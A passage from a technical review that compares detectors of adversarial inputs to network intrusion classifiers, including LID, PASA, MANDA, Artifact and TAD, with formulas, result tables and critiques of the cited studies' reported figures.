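$$M(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

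Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud with roughly the same shape, and that adversarial inputs fall outside all of them. This is doubtful for traffic. A two-class intrusion classifier puts port scans and denial of service in the same "malicious" class, whose average may lie in empty space between the two, so clean attacks could be far from their class average.

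The formula can also run directly on feature rows, but it needs the inverse of $\Sigma$, which doesn't exist if one column is constant or duplicates another. The original CIC-IDS2017 table has both problems. The usual fix is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Suppose FGSM raises one copy of a duplicated column by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ this adds 200 to $M(x)$, more than the typical total for a clean row of 78 features. With $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ it adds a negligible 0.2. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore determine whether the detector works, even though it is only detecting a mismatch between duplicated columns.

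### Feature squeezing and reconstruction error

Feature squeezing simplifies an input and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. If $g(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities and $s$ is one of several simplifications, the score is

$$\max_s \|g(x) - g(s(x))\|_1$$

Some image-domain detectors simplify the input, on the assumption that an adversarial change depends on fine detail, so simplifying undoes the attack but barely changes the model's answer for a clean input. One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour depth by rounding each pixel's brightness to fewer levels. Rounding to 16 levels erases most of the information in a duration column that runs from 0 to 600 seconds, because the levels are 40 seconds apart and every flow shorter than 20 seconds gets a duration of zero.

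Another simplification smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. Adjacent pixels usually show the same object, but a flow record may have a port number next to a duration, and the median of those values means nothing. The result would also change if someone reordered the columns. Researchers could still compare the model's outputs before and after simplifying a flow, but they would have to invent a suitable simplification and would then be testing a new detector.

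Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, tested feature squeezing on images alongside MagNet, which measures reconstruction error. MagNet trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on clean data only. Its score is the size of the difference between the input and the reproduction:

$$E(x) = \|x - \mathrm{AE}(x)\|$$

The autoencoder should reproduce adversarial inputs badly because it was not trained on anything like them. This formula doesn't require an image, and an autoencoder for tables can use ordinary fully connected layers. It could learn that a flow's rate equals its bytes divided by its duration, and reproduce a row badly when an attack has broken that relation. But the detector might miss the contradiction if the scaling makes it too small. In the first section's example, the altered flow's rate should be 750 bytes per second. If the row still gives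 3,000 and the fastest flow in the table reached a gigabyte per second, the discrepancy on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.000002. Rare kinds of clean attack may produce much larger errors because the autoencoder has few examples of them to learn from.

### Testing a batch

Grosse and colleagues proposed a statistical test on a whole batch of inputs. It compares a batch $A$ of known clean inputs with a new batch $B$, using a kernel $k$ that gives high values to similar pairs, such as the Gaussian in Feinman and colleagues' density score. One standard measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

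$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B) = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the inputs between the two batches and counts how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much as the original ones.

The test can run on feature rows unchanged, but it assumes that all clean batches come from the same distribution. A batch recorded during an ordinary denial-of-service attack contains no adversarial examples but differs greatly from normal morning traffic. The test also can't identify which flows in a batch are adversarial, and it is weak when there are few of them. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the batch, the expected squared discrepancy is multiplied by $p^2$, so a batch with one adversarial flow in 100 gives a ten-thousandth of the signal of a fully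 adversarial batch.

### Units and categories

Density, LID, reconstruction error and the batch test all depend on how the researcher scales the columns. For example, the two-second flow from the first section has 10 forward packets. Suppose one neighbour differs only in lasting a millisecond longer, and another differs only in having 500 forward packets. With duration in microseconds, the differences are 1,000 and 490, so the second neighbour is closer. If the researcher instead scales each column to run from 0 to 1, with maximums of 600 seconds and 200,000 packets, the differences are 0.0000017 and 0.00245, and the first neighbour is more than 1,000 times closer.

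LID uses ratios of distances, so it stays the same when every column is multiplied by the same number but changes when columns are scaled by different amounts. The exact Mahalanobis distance on raw rows is unaffected by rescaling, but the constant $\lambda$ makes it depend on scale again. Scores on hidden layers depend on input scaling indirectly, because scaling affects what the network learns.

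Categories need a different treatment because one change of category can outweigh all the numerical differences between two flows. One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Two flows with different protocols then differ by 1 in two columns, which puts them at least $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart. Two flows that differ only by 0.05 in each of 35 numerical columns are 0.30 apart.

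This affects LID too. Neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give an estimate of 1.7. If the fourth neighbour also has a different protocol, its distance rises to 1.47 and the estimate falls to 0.64. Attacks that treat one-hot columns like any others are also a problem for a benchmark, because they can produce a flow that is 0.99 TCP and 0.01 UDP, which a check for fractions would catch without any detector.

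### LID on intrusion data

*A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes DLL-IDS, an intrusion detection system that includes an LID detector. A neural network classifies each flow, and the detector examines the network's activations to judge whether someone has altered the flow. If the detector flags it, a second classifier decides whether the flow is malicious using label spreading, which assigns labels according to nearby labelled examples.

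Yuan and colleagues tested the system on NSL-KDD and on the institute's 2018 dataset. For NSL-KDD, they encoded 41 features as 128 numbers and used a network with five hidden layers. They let the attacks change only the 35 features they considered changeable, which avoided fractional categories. For the 2018 data, they padded 78 features with three zeros to make a 9 × 9 grid and trained a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring cells. Cells in this grid are neighbours only because of the column order, so that order influences the activations and hence the LID.

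The detector uses 10 neighbours and replaces Ma and colleagues' logistic regression with a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. The reported results are mostly for denial-of-service traffic. The table shows the percentage of adversarial flows that the detector caught when the attacks could change the data by 5%, 10% or 20%. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the shortest step across the decision boundary.

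| Attack | NSL-KDD: 5% / 10% / 20% | 2018 dataset: 5% / 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.3 / 88.1 / 90.1 | 87.1 / 95.0 / 74.4 |
| BIM | 79.1 / 82.9 / 85.7 | 94.5 / 87.5 / 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 83.2 / 95.1 / 96.6 | 82.6 / 89.0 / 92.6 |
| CW | 72.8 / 78.1 / 83.4 | 91.3 / 98.4 / 88.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger changes are easier to detect. This is true for every attack on NSL-KDD, but only for DeepFool on the 2018 data, where detection of BIM falls from 94.5% to 79.0% as the allowed change grows.

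The false-positive rate is uncertain. In this comparison, the detector wrongly flagged 3.1% of clean NSL-KDD flows and 3.7% of clean flows from 2018. Another table in the paper, which compares several final classifiers on NSL-KDD, gives a rate of 11.0% for the support vector machine. The training procedure leaves out the inputs with random noise that Ma and colleagues included as non-adversarial examples. Without them, the detector may have learned to flag any perturbation, including harmless noise.

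The rival detector in the comparison is labelled "Artifact", but its description matches the part of MANDA that tests closeness to the decision boundary and includes nothing about Feinman and colleagues' method. The rival flagged 17.9% of clean flows on NSL-KDD and 11.7% on the 2018 data, more than the detector it was compared with, and usually caught fewer adversarial flows.

The complete system raised intrusion-detection accuracy under the CW attack from 17.9% to 71.7% on NSL-KDD, but it isn't clear how much of this gain is due to the detector. In a separate test on the same dataset, the label-spreading classifier alone had an accuracy of 77.8% under CW and 94.3% on clean flows, where the full system had 91.8%. The two tests may have used different samples and budgets, but the results suggest that the label-spreading classifier could have handled all the traffic by itself.

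### PASA on images and flows

Bhusal and colleagues tested their own detector, PASA, on four image datasets and on the version of CIC-IDS2017 that Engelen and colleagues corrected. PASA adds a little random noise to an input and measures how much the network's response changes. If $x'$ is the noisy copy and $Z$ gives the logits, the first measurement is

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_1$$

The second measurement concerns attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer. PASA calculates them with a method called integrated gradients:

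$$IG_i(x,u) = (x_i-u_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F(u+\alpha(x-u))\,d\alpha, \qquad \delta_2 = \|IG(x',u)-IG(x,u)\|_1$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $u$ is a baseline that represents the absence of information. A black image is a natural baseline for pictures, but an all-zero row is less natural for traffic because, with features scaled from 0 to 1, it describes a flow with the minimum value of every feature. Bhusal and colleagues also show that in a one-layer network, the change in attributions is roughly proportional to the change in output. The second measurement may therefore add little to the first in a shallow traffic classifier.

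Noise changed the logits more for adversarial images than for clean ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, so anyone applying the method to a new table has to find out which pattern holds. The right amount of noise also varies, from 0.0005 of the input's range for traffic to 0.35 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues call PASA unsupervised because it learns its thresholds from clean data, but they chose the noise level using a validation set that included adversarial examples.

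For traffic, they scaled the features to between 0 and 1, one-hot encoded the categories, merged all attack types into one class and trained a small neural network. They acknowledge that their feature-space attacks may produce rows that no real traffic could match. PASA's AUC was 0.99 for FGSM and BIM, 0.98 for PGD and CW, and 0.97 for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The only detector they compared it with on traffic was U-LOO, which measures how widely the attributions spread. Its AUC was between 0.63 and 0.76.

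The table gives the average AUC across the attacks on each dataset. The two photograph columns are for ResNet, a deep image network. TWS is another detector that adds noise to the input.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASA | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| U-LOO | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| MagNet | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Feature squeezing | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.39 | not tested |
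| TWS | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.45 | not tested |

MagNet's omission from the traffic test is important because MagNet was the best detector on MNIST, which has the smallest images of the four datasets. Bhusal and colleagues excluded it because it was designed for images and needs an autoencoder, but autoencoders can also process tables. They had a stronger reason to exclude feature squeezing, since its filters do need images.

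They excluded TWS because noise hardly changed the class probabilities of their two-class model. This is likely because the model was extremely confident, which can happen with any number of classes. If the logits move from (10, −10) to (8, −8), they change by 4 in total, but the larger probability falls by only about 0.0000001. PASA avoids this problem by using logits, and a version of TWS could do the same.

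PASA's success on traffic is also hard to reconcile with Bhusal and colleagues' explanation for its failures on MNIST, where its AUC was 0.55 to 0.62 for BIM and 0.58 for CW. They attribute those failures to the images' low resolution, which gives integrated gradients few features to work with, but a flow row has far fewer features than the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Either the explanation is incomplete or the altered flows were unusually easy to detect, perhaps because the changes broke relations between columns.

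Several details make the 0.98 less certain. The traffic classifier's accuracy is 99.04% in the text but 80.18% in an appendix table. About 81% of flows in the corrected dataset are benign, so labelling every flow benign would achieve roughly the lower accuracy. The paper also describes two decision rules, one in which PASA flags an input if either measurement fails its threshold and one in which both must fail. If each measurement had a 5% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 9.75% under the first rule and 0.25% under the second.

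A detector can also have a high AUC but a low detection rate at a strict threshold. On CIFAR-10, PASA had an AUC of 0.93 against BIM at one attack strength, yet it caught only 24% of the adversarial images when its threshold allowed 1% false positives. The traffic comparison reports only AUCs, so it doesn't show detection rates at a strict threshold.

### How much depends on the adaptation

Yuan and colleagues' LID detector performed better on NSL-KDD with a support vector machine as its final classifier than with the logistic regression from the image study. The support vector machine raised the share of FGSM flows caught from 68.6% to 87.9% and lowered the share of clean flows wrongly flagged from 14.3% to 11.0%. A team that had kept the original design might have concluded that LID transfers poorly to traffic. A bad result from a transplanted detector may therefore be due to the particular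 version tested, while a good result shows that at least one version of the idea can separate the altered rows from the clean ones in that test.

Researchers usually put more work into their own detector than into its rivals, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. Choosing the number of neighbours, layer or noise level on the same flows used for the final test also inflates the result. Ma and colleagues avoided both problems when they compared LID with density estimation. They tuned LID's number of neighbours and the density estimate's bandwidth using only training data. A traffic study could also use only training data to choose the layer, column scaling and final classifier for each detector, then set every detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on separate clean flows.

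## Two comparisons of the same detectors with opposite rankings

Wang and colleagues designed MANDA for network traffic and found that it detected adversarial flows made from CIC-IDS2017 better than Artifact did. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) compared the same two detectors on the same dataset and found that Artifact was better against standard attacks, but MANDA was better against a new attack they had built. Some possible causes of the reversal depend on how MANDA calculates its scores.

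### A second opinion on the class

MANDA assumes that an adversarial flow's features stay close to those of other malicious flows, even when the classifier labels it benign, because the flow must still work as an attack. Wang and colleagues distinguish two cases, and MANDA has one score for each. In Case A, the benign and malicious classes are well separated, and the adversarial flow lies near the malicious flows and far from the benign ones. In Case B, the classes overlap and the adversarial flow is close to both.

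The score for Case A needs a second opinion on which class a flow belongs to. MANDA gets it from label spreading, the method that DLL-IDS uses to reclassify flagged flows. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, introduced this version of it. The method treats flows as points in a graph and gives each pair a weight that shrinks with distance:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad W_{ii}=0$$

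With $\sigma = 1$, two flows at distance 1 have a weight of 0.61, and two at distance 3 have a weight of 0.011. The next step divides each weight by the square roots of the two flows' total weights, which gives a matrix $S$. Known labels go into a table $Y$ with one row per flow and one column per class. A labelled flow has a 1 in the column for its class, and an unlabelled flow has only zeros. The algorithm then repeats the update

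$$F(t+1) = \alpha S F(t) + (1-\alpha) Y$$

In each round, a flow's class scores become a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its own original label. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the neighbours have most of the influence. They also prove that the process always converges to the same answer:

$$F^* = (1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}Y$$

Rescaling a flow's row of $F^*$ to sum to 1 gives a probability for each class. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with two interlocking crescents of points, with only one labelled point in each. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled point mislabels parts of both crescents, whereas label spreading classifies them correctly because it passes labels from neighbour to neighbour along each crescent. In MANDA, the crescents correspond to the "manifolds" of benign and malicious traffic.

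The method is hard to apply to a large dataset because $W$ has a row and a column for every flow. Wang and colleagues had 1,933,420 training flows from CIC-IDS2017, and a full matrix would take about 30 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. They must have used a sample of the flows or kept only the links between close neighbours, but they don't say which. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm also labels only points that are already in the graph. To label a new flow, the implementer has to either add it to the graph, which changes the calculation, or approximate its label from the existing points.

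### The two scores and the noise test

Let $p$ be the class probabilities from label spreading and $q$ those from the intrusion classifier. The manifold score measures how much they disagree:

$$s_1 = \|p\| + \|q\| - \|p+q\|$$

The bars must stand for ordinary Euclidean length. If they stood for the sum of the absolute values, the score would be zero for every flow, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Two vectors that point the same way also give zero, and the score grows as their directions diverge. Here are three invented flows that the classifier considers 90% likely to be benign:

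| Label spreading (benign, malicious) | Classifier (benign, malicious) | Manifold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 |

The second row is an example of Case A and gets a high score. The third is an example of Case B. Label spreading doesn't clearly favor one class, so the disagreement is small and the flow could easily pass as clean.

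For Case B, MANDA tests whether the flow is close to the classifier's decision boundary. It makes $N$ copies of the flow, adds random Gaussian noise $\eta_i$ to each, and runs them all through the classifier $g$:

$$s_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g(x+\eta_i)\| - \left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x+\eta_i)\right\|$$

If every copy gets the same probabilities, the boundary score is zero. If half the copies get (0.9, 0.1) and the other half get (0.1, 0.9), the average length is 0.91. The average vector is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is 0.71, so the score is 0.20. The boundary score resembles Artifact's uncertainty score, but it disturbs the input instead of the network, so the classifier doesn't need dropout.

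Wang and colleagues argue that when the classes overlap and the classifier is accurate, an adversarial flow is very likely to be close to the decision boundary. They state this as a proposition but don't prove it. The claim is more plausible for CW, whose minimal changes tend to stop just across the boundary, than for FGSM, whose single step may go well past it. On NSL-KDD, at a 5% false-positive rate, the boundary score alone caught 71.0% of CW flows, 27.9% of BIM flows and 17.3% of FGSM flows.

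A logistic regression combines the two scores into a probability that the flow is adversarial:

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1 s_1+w_2 s_2)}}$$

Wang and colleagues learned the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $b$ from a mix of clean flows and adversarial examples, which they made by running attacks on training flows. Either score can work on its own with a threshold set on clean data, but the combined detector needs adversarial examples for training. Wang and colleagues criticise Artifact for needing many of these. MANDA learns only three numbers, so it may need fewer, but it still needs some, and they don't specify which attack produced them.

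### Why several classes weaken the boundary score

On CIC-IDS2017, Wang and colleagues used a multi-class classifier, which identifies the type of attack. The boundary score alone had an AUC of only 0.655 for both FGSM and BIM, and 0.849 for CW. They blame the noise, which had the same strength for every flow.

Suppose one flow lies between two classes that are 1 unit apart, and another lies between two classes that are 100 units apart. Both flows are 0.8 units from the nearest boundary. Relative to the distance between its classes, the first flow is far from the boundary and the second is very close to it. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 moves copies of both flows across the boundary, so the detector wrongly flags the first. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 leaves almost no copies of either flow crossing, so the detector misses the second, and no single noise level suits both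 flows.

To check this explanation, they trained three two-class classifiers on the same dataset, each separating benign traffic from one type of attack. Under FGSM, the boundary score's AUC rose to 0.950 for denial of service, 0.917 for port scans and 0.892 for distributed denial of service. The improvement fits the explanation, but these are the three largest attack types in the dataset, so the test also removed the rare classes.

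The obvious remedy is to adjust the noise to the distance between the classes. The journal paper lists this adjustment as a contribution in its introduction, but its results section describes constant noise and leaves the adjustment to future work. The published AUCs for CIC-IDS2017 are therefore for the version with constant noise.

### The original study

Wang and colleagues first presented MANDA at a conference in 2021, with tests on NSL-KDD and MNIST's handwritten digits. The journal version added CIC-IDS2017. Each test combined successful adversarial examples with an equal number of randomly chosen clean inputs. The NSL-KDD results are for a two-class classifier that separates denial of service from normal traffic. The table gives AUCs.

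| Dataset and attack | Manifold score alone | Boundary score alone | MANDA | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, FGSM | 0.979 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.898 |
| NSL-KDD, BIM | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| NSL-KDD, CW | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.912 |
| CIC-IDS2017, FGSM | 0.979 | 0.655 | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| CIC-IDS2017, BIM | 0.980 | 0.655 | 0.969 | 0.912 |
| CIC-IDS2017, CW | 0.964 | 0.849 | 0.976 | 0.827 |
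| MNIST, FGSM | 0.976 | 0.924 | 0.973 | 0.905 |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.953 |
| MNIST, CW | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

MANDA had a higher AUC than Artifact in all ten tests. Most of its success comes from the manifold score. For FGSM and BIM on CIC-IDS2017, the boundary score was so weak that adding it to the manifold score lowered the AUC, although the combination produced fewer false positives at a detection rate of 95%.

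The MNIST results are useful because few studies test the same detectors on both images and network traffic. Artifact's average AUC across FGSM, BIM and CW was only slightly lower on NSL-KDD (0.90) and CIC-IDS2017 (0.89) than on MNIST (0.93), but its detection rate at 5% false positives differed much more. At that rate, it caught between 53% and 80% of adversarial digits, depending on the attack, but only 13% to 28% of adversarial flows on NSL-KDD. When the threshold allowed 15% false positives, it caught more than 96% of those flows. MANDA's detection rate at 5% false positives was similar on both datasets, at 89% to 99% on MNIST and 93% to 98% on NSL-KDD.

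This comparison still doesn't isolate the difference between images and tables, because the classifiers differed too. The image classifier had four convolutional layers, whereas the traffic classifier had one small hidden layer. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt MANDA for images. They trained an autoencoder on the digits and used its encoder to compress each image from 784 pixels to 64 features. MANDA's consistent results therefore come from a version that processed each image as a short row of numbers.

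The conference and journal abstracts both give MANDA a true-positive rate of 98.41% at a 5% false-positive rate, and the introductions specify that this was under CW on NSL-KDD. In the results tables of both papers, however, MANDA caught 95.93% of CW flows, and its best rate for any attack was 98.04%, under BIM. The papers make the small mistake of crediting MANDA with the 98.41% that one of its components, the manifold score, achieved alone under BIM.

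The two papers also describe different attacks but report identical results for NSL-KDD. In the conference version, the attacks could not change categorical features and could change each other feature by at most a fixed share of its range. The journal version also bars them from changing features that affect what the flow does and requires them to change correlated features consistently. Either the original code already applied these extra rules, or the journal paper reuses results from the less restricted attacks.

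### The NetDiffuser study

Kumar and colleagues focused mainly on a new attack, NetDiffuser. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. The attack adds noise to a real flow and then removes it, changing some of the features between steps to push the flow towards a wrong classification. Each denoising step pulls the flow back towards typical traffic, so the result should look more natural than a flow made by FGSM alone.

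They tested MANDA and Artifact against three standard attacks and a diffusion version of each. One of the standard attacks, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), is a multi-step attack that chooses its directions differently from PGD. Besides CIC-IDS2017, they used UNSW-NB15, which has nine categories of attack, and CICDDoS2019, which has many kinds of distributed denial-of-service attack. The results below are all for a classifier with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Each cell gives Artifact's AUC first and MANDA's second.

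| Attack | CIC-IDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | CICDDoS2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.990 / 0.890 | 0.999 / 0.918 | 0.941 / 0.993 |
| PGD | 0.995 / 0.899 | 1.000 / 0.917 | 0.916 / 0.991 |
| ACG | 0.998 / 0.939 | 0.955 / 0.904 | 0.967 / 0.991 |
| FGSM with diffusion | 0.525 / 0.858 | 0.502 / 0.758 | 0.632 / 0.922 |
| PGD with diffusion | 0.537 / 0.856 | 0.477 / 0.758 | 0.666 / 0.935 |
| ACG with diffusion | 0.526 / 0.887 | 0.466 / 0.720 | 0.652 / 0.972 |

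The ranking depends on the dataset and the attack even within this study. Against standard attacks, Artifact was better on CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, and MANDA was better on CICDDoS2019. Against diffusion-generated flows, MANDA was better on all three datasets, and Artifact was close to chance on two.

Artifact's collapse makes sense because it flags inputs in sparse regions, and the diffusion model moves altered flows back into dense ones. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between clean and altered flows with the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic used in the batch test. On CIC-IDS2017, the distance fell from 0.593 for FGSM to 0.036 for the diffusion version, and from 0.488 to 0.008 for ACG. MANDA's manifold score can still detect an altered flow that isn't unusual if label spreading puts the flow in its original class and the classifier puts it in another.

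Many diffusion-generated flows didn't fool the classifier, however. Its accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 was 95.3% before any attack, 5.6% under FGSM and 70.1% under the diffusion version of FGSM. If the last figure covers only altered flows, the classifier still labeled about 70% of them correctly. Kumar and colleagues don't specify whether they removed these flows before testing the detectors.

If a detector ranked every successful flow above every clean one but couldn't distinguish failed attempts from clean flows, its AUC would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. Artifact's AUC was 0.525, so indistinguishable failures alone can't explain its whole decline. MANDA's was 0.858, so either the test excluded most of the failures or MANDA flagged many of them too. If MANDA flagged them, part of its success came from detecting changes that did no harm.

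The abstract claims that NetDiffuser reduces detectors' AUCs by "at least 0.267", and by up to 0.534 in some cases. But 0.267 is close to MANDA's largest decline, and matches its drop from 0.923 to 0.656 under PGD on UNSW-NB15, for a classifier with five hidden layers. MANDA's AUC fell much less in many other tests, such as by 0.03 for FGSM on CIC-IDS2017 and by 0.02 for ACG on CICDDoS2019. The body of the paper correctly describes 0.267 as a maximum.

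The 0.534 for Artifact seems to come from comparing two different attacks, since it is exactly Artifact's AUC under ordinary PGD on UNSW-NB15 (0.9996) minus its AUC under the diffusion version of ACG (0.4656). The largest decline between an attack and its own diffusion version is 0.523. Kumar and colleagues also write that NetDiffuser lowered MANDA's AUC consistently across datasets and classifiers, but for a two-layer convolutional network on CICDDoS2019, the AUC rose from 0.998 under FGSM to 0.999 under the diffusion version.

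### What could explain the reversal

Only FGSM appears in both studies under the same name, but BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, so we can compare the studies fairly directly on two attacks on CIC-IDS2017. In Wang and colleagues' study, MANDA's AUC was higher than Artifact's by 0.04 for FGSM and 0.06 for BIM. In Kumar and colleagues' study, MANDA's AUC was lower than Artifact's by 0.10 for both FGSM and PGD.

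Kumar and colleagues noticed the contradiction. They point out that both studies used the same architecture and suggest that the results are sensitive to preprocessing, implementation details or the handling of the dataset. They didn't test any of these possibilities. The two classifiers do have the same hidden layer, but much else in the experiments was different:

| | Wang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
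|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Benign or one of several attack types | Benign or malicious |
| Flows from CIC-IDS2017 | 2,416,775, with 1,933,420 for training | Balanced subset of 60,000, with half for the classifier and half for the diffusion model |
| Features | 78 | 77, without ports or addresses |
| Limit on standard attacks | 5% of a feature's range, with some features fixed and correlated ones changed together | Budget of 0.3 |
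| Direction of attack | Malicious to benign only | Threat model includes both directions |
| Altered flows in the detector test | Successful ones only | Not specified, possibly all |

Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so any explanation based on them is conjecture. The most visible difference is the classifier's task, which should have helped MANDA, because the boundary score improved greatly when Wang and colleagues switched to two-class classifiers. But each of those classifiers handled a single type of attack, whereas Kumar and colleagues merged all the types into one malicious class. Some types are probably much closer to benign traffic than others, so the problem with constant noise could have remained.

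Class sizes may help explain why Artifact did better in the second study. Feinman and colleagues' density formula gives higher densities to flows in larger classes, a bias that disappears when classes are balanced. All of Wang and colleagues' adversarial flows from CIC-IDS2017 were classified as benign, by far the largest class, which would make them look normal next to clean flows from small attack classes. If about a fifth of the clean flows were malicious, this bias could lower the density score's AUC by up to 0.2. Artifact's AUCs in the two studies differ by less than 0.1. This explanation only works if Wang and colleagues used the formula without dividing by class size, which they don't specify.

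The size of the changes could have affected both detectors. If features run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is six times the 5% limit. Such large changes could push flows far from all the training data, where Artifact's density score works best. They also undermine MANDA's assumption that an adversarial flow stays near its original class, since label spreading has little information to use when a flow has no close neighbours. The diffusion results fit this explanation, because Artifact lost its advantage once the altered flows moved back towards real traffic. On CICDDoS2019, however, MANDA was better against standard attacks with the same budget, which this explanation doesn't account for.

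Repeated rows may have helped MANDA in the first study. Wang and colleagues split the flows at random and used 80% for training. They don't report removing duplicates. A clean test flow with copies in the training set will usually get the same class from label spreading as from the classifier. Duplicates would matter less in a small subset. If Kumar and colleagues chose their 30,000 malicious flows at random from the original table, an attack row with 20 copies would appear in the subset about once on average.

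The two versions of MANDA may also have used different settings. Neither paper reports the graph's $\sigma$, the strength of the noise or the number of noisy copies, and each of these can change the scores. Kumar and colleagues' lower results for MANDA on CIC-IDS2017 held across four classifiers, including a deeper network and two convolutional networks. Its AUCs for standard attacks ranged from 0.843 to 0.939, while the lowest AUC that Wang and colleagues report for the full detector on that dataset is 0.964.

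The developers' stake in the results probably matters less here than in most comparisons. Wang and colleagues had a reason to tune MANDA more carefully than Artifact, but Kumar and colleagues had invented neither detector. Both studies give a single AUC for each test, with no measure of how much it would vary with a different split or random seed. Running both detectors on the same flows and changing only the budget, then only the class balance, would do more to explain the reversal than a third overall ranking.

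### Running times

The studies' results differ even more on speed. Wang and colleagues report that MANDA takes about 0.26 milliseconds to check one input. Kumar and colleagues report that it takes 50 minutes for 2,000 samples, or 1.5 seconds each, which is almost 5,800 times as long. Checking all 2,830,743 flows in CIC-IDS2017, which cover five days of traffic, would take about 12 minutes at the first speed and 49 days at the second. Artifact took 3 minutes and 4 seconds in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. If that was also for 2,000 samples, it was about 16 times as fast as MANDA.

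Both teams used a desktop computer with a graphics card, so hardware can't account for a gap of this size. A more likely cause is how each implementation handles the graph. Rebuilding it to include each new batch of flows repeats most of the work every time, while building it in advance and estimating a new flow's label from its neighbours can be very fast. Kumar and colleagues' 50 minutes may also include training. Wang and colleagues' 0.26 milliseconds is probably a rough figure, because they give the same time for the manifold score, the boundary score and the complete detector, even though the complete detector has to calculate both scores.

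## Detectors trained on traffic data and tested within and across attacks

The ranking of MANDA and Artifact changed with the attack that produced the test flows. A detector's results can also depend on the attack that produced its training flows, since one trained on FGSM examples may learn to recognise only FGSM. *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022) measured this by training detectors on one attack and testing them on others. Other researchers avoid the problem by training on unaltered traffic, or look for signs of an attack in a series of packets or flows instead of a single row.

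### TAD's training data

TAD uses four attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW) on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017. For each attack, Debicha and colleagues labelled every row of the original dataset clean and added an altered copy of each, labelled adversarial. A fifth version mixes the attacks, with a quarter of the altered rows from each. The attacks could change a feature by at most 10% and could not change features such as protocol, service and flags. The altered half seems to include rows that failed to fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues excluded such rows from their tests of MANDA.

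The attacker in these experiments has full knowledge of the intrusion classifier but no knowledge of the detectors. The paper calls this a kind of grey-box setting. *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (Debicha, 2023), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on TAD, calls it white-box.

Each detector starts as a copy of part of the intrusion classifier, which has three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The first detector has one copied layer, the second has two and the third has all three. Each also has two new layers, and the whole network is trained to separate clean rows from altered ones. Reusing a trained network for a new task is called transfer learning.

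On FGSM examples from NSL-KDD, the retrained copies scored about 97%. Detectors that froze the copied layers and trained only the new ones scored 84% to 86%. The classifier's own activations were therefore less useful for detecting FGSM than those of a retrained copy, which may handicap detectors such as Artifact that use the classifier's activations. Retraining the classifier's layers without copying them first also worked well but lowered the classifier's own F1 score by 0.6 to 4.8 points.

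### Combining several detectors

Debicha and colleagues also built a second intrusion classifier, modelled on an earlier system called Kitsune. It divides the features into groups (nine for NSL-KDD and five for CIC-IDS2017), gives each group to a separate network, and combines the networks' outputs in a final network. TAD attaches a detector to each group's network. Most of these detectors may miss an attack that changes only a few features, so the rule for combining their outputs matters.

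The paper compares three rules. Majority voting counts each detector equally, and averaging takes the mean of their probabilities. The Dempster-Shafer rule multiplies the detectors' beliefs together. If each detector divides all its belief between "adversarial" and "clean", with a share $p_i$ for adversarial, the combined belief is

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

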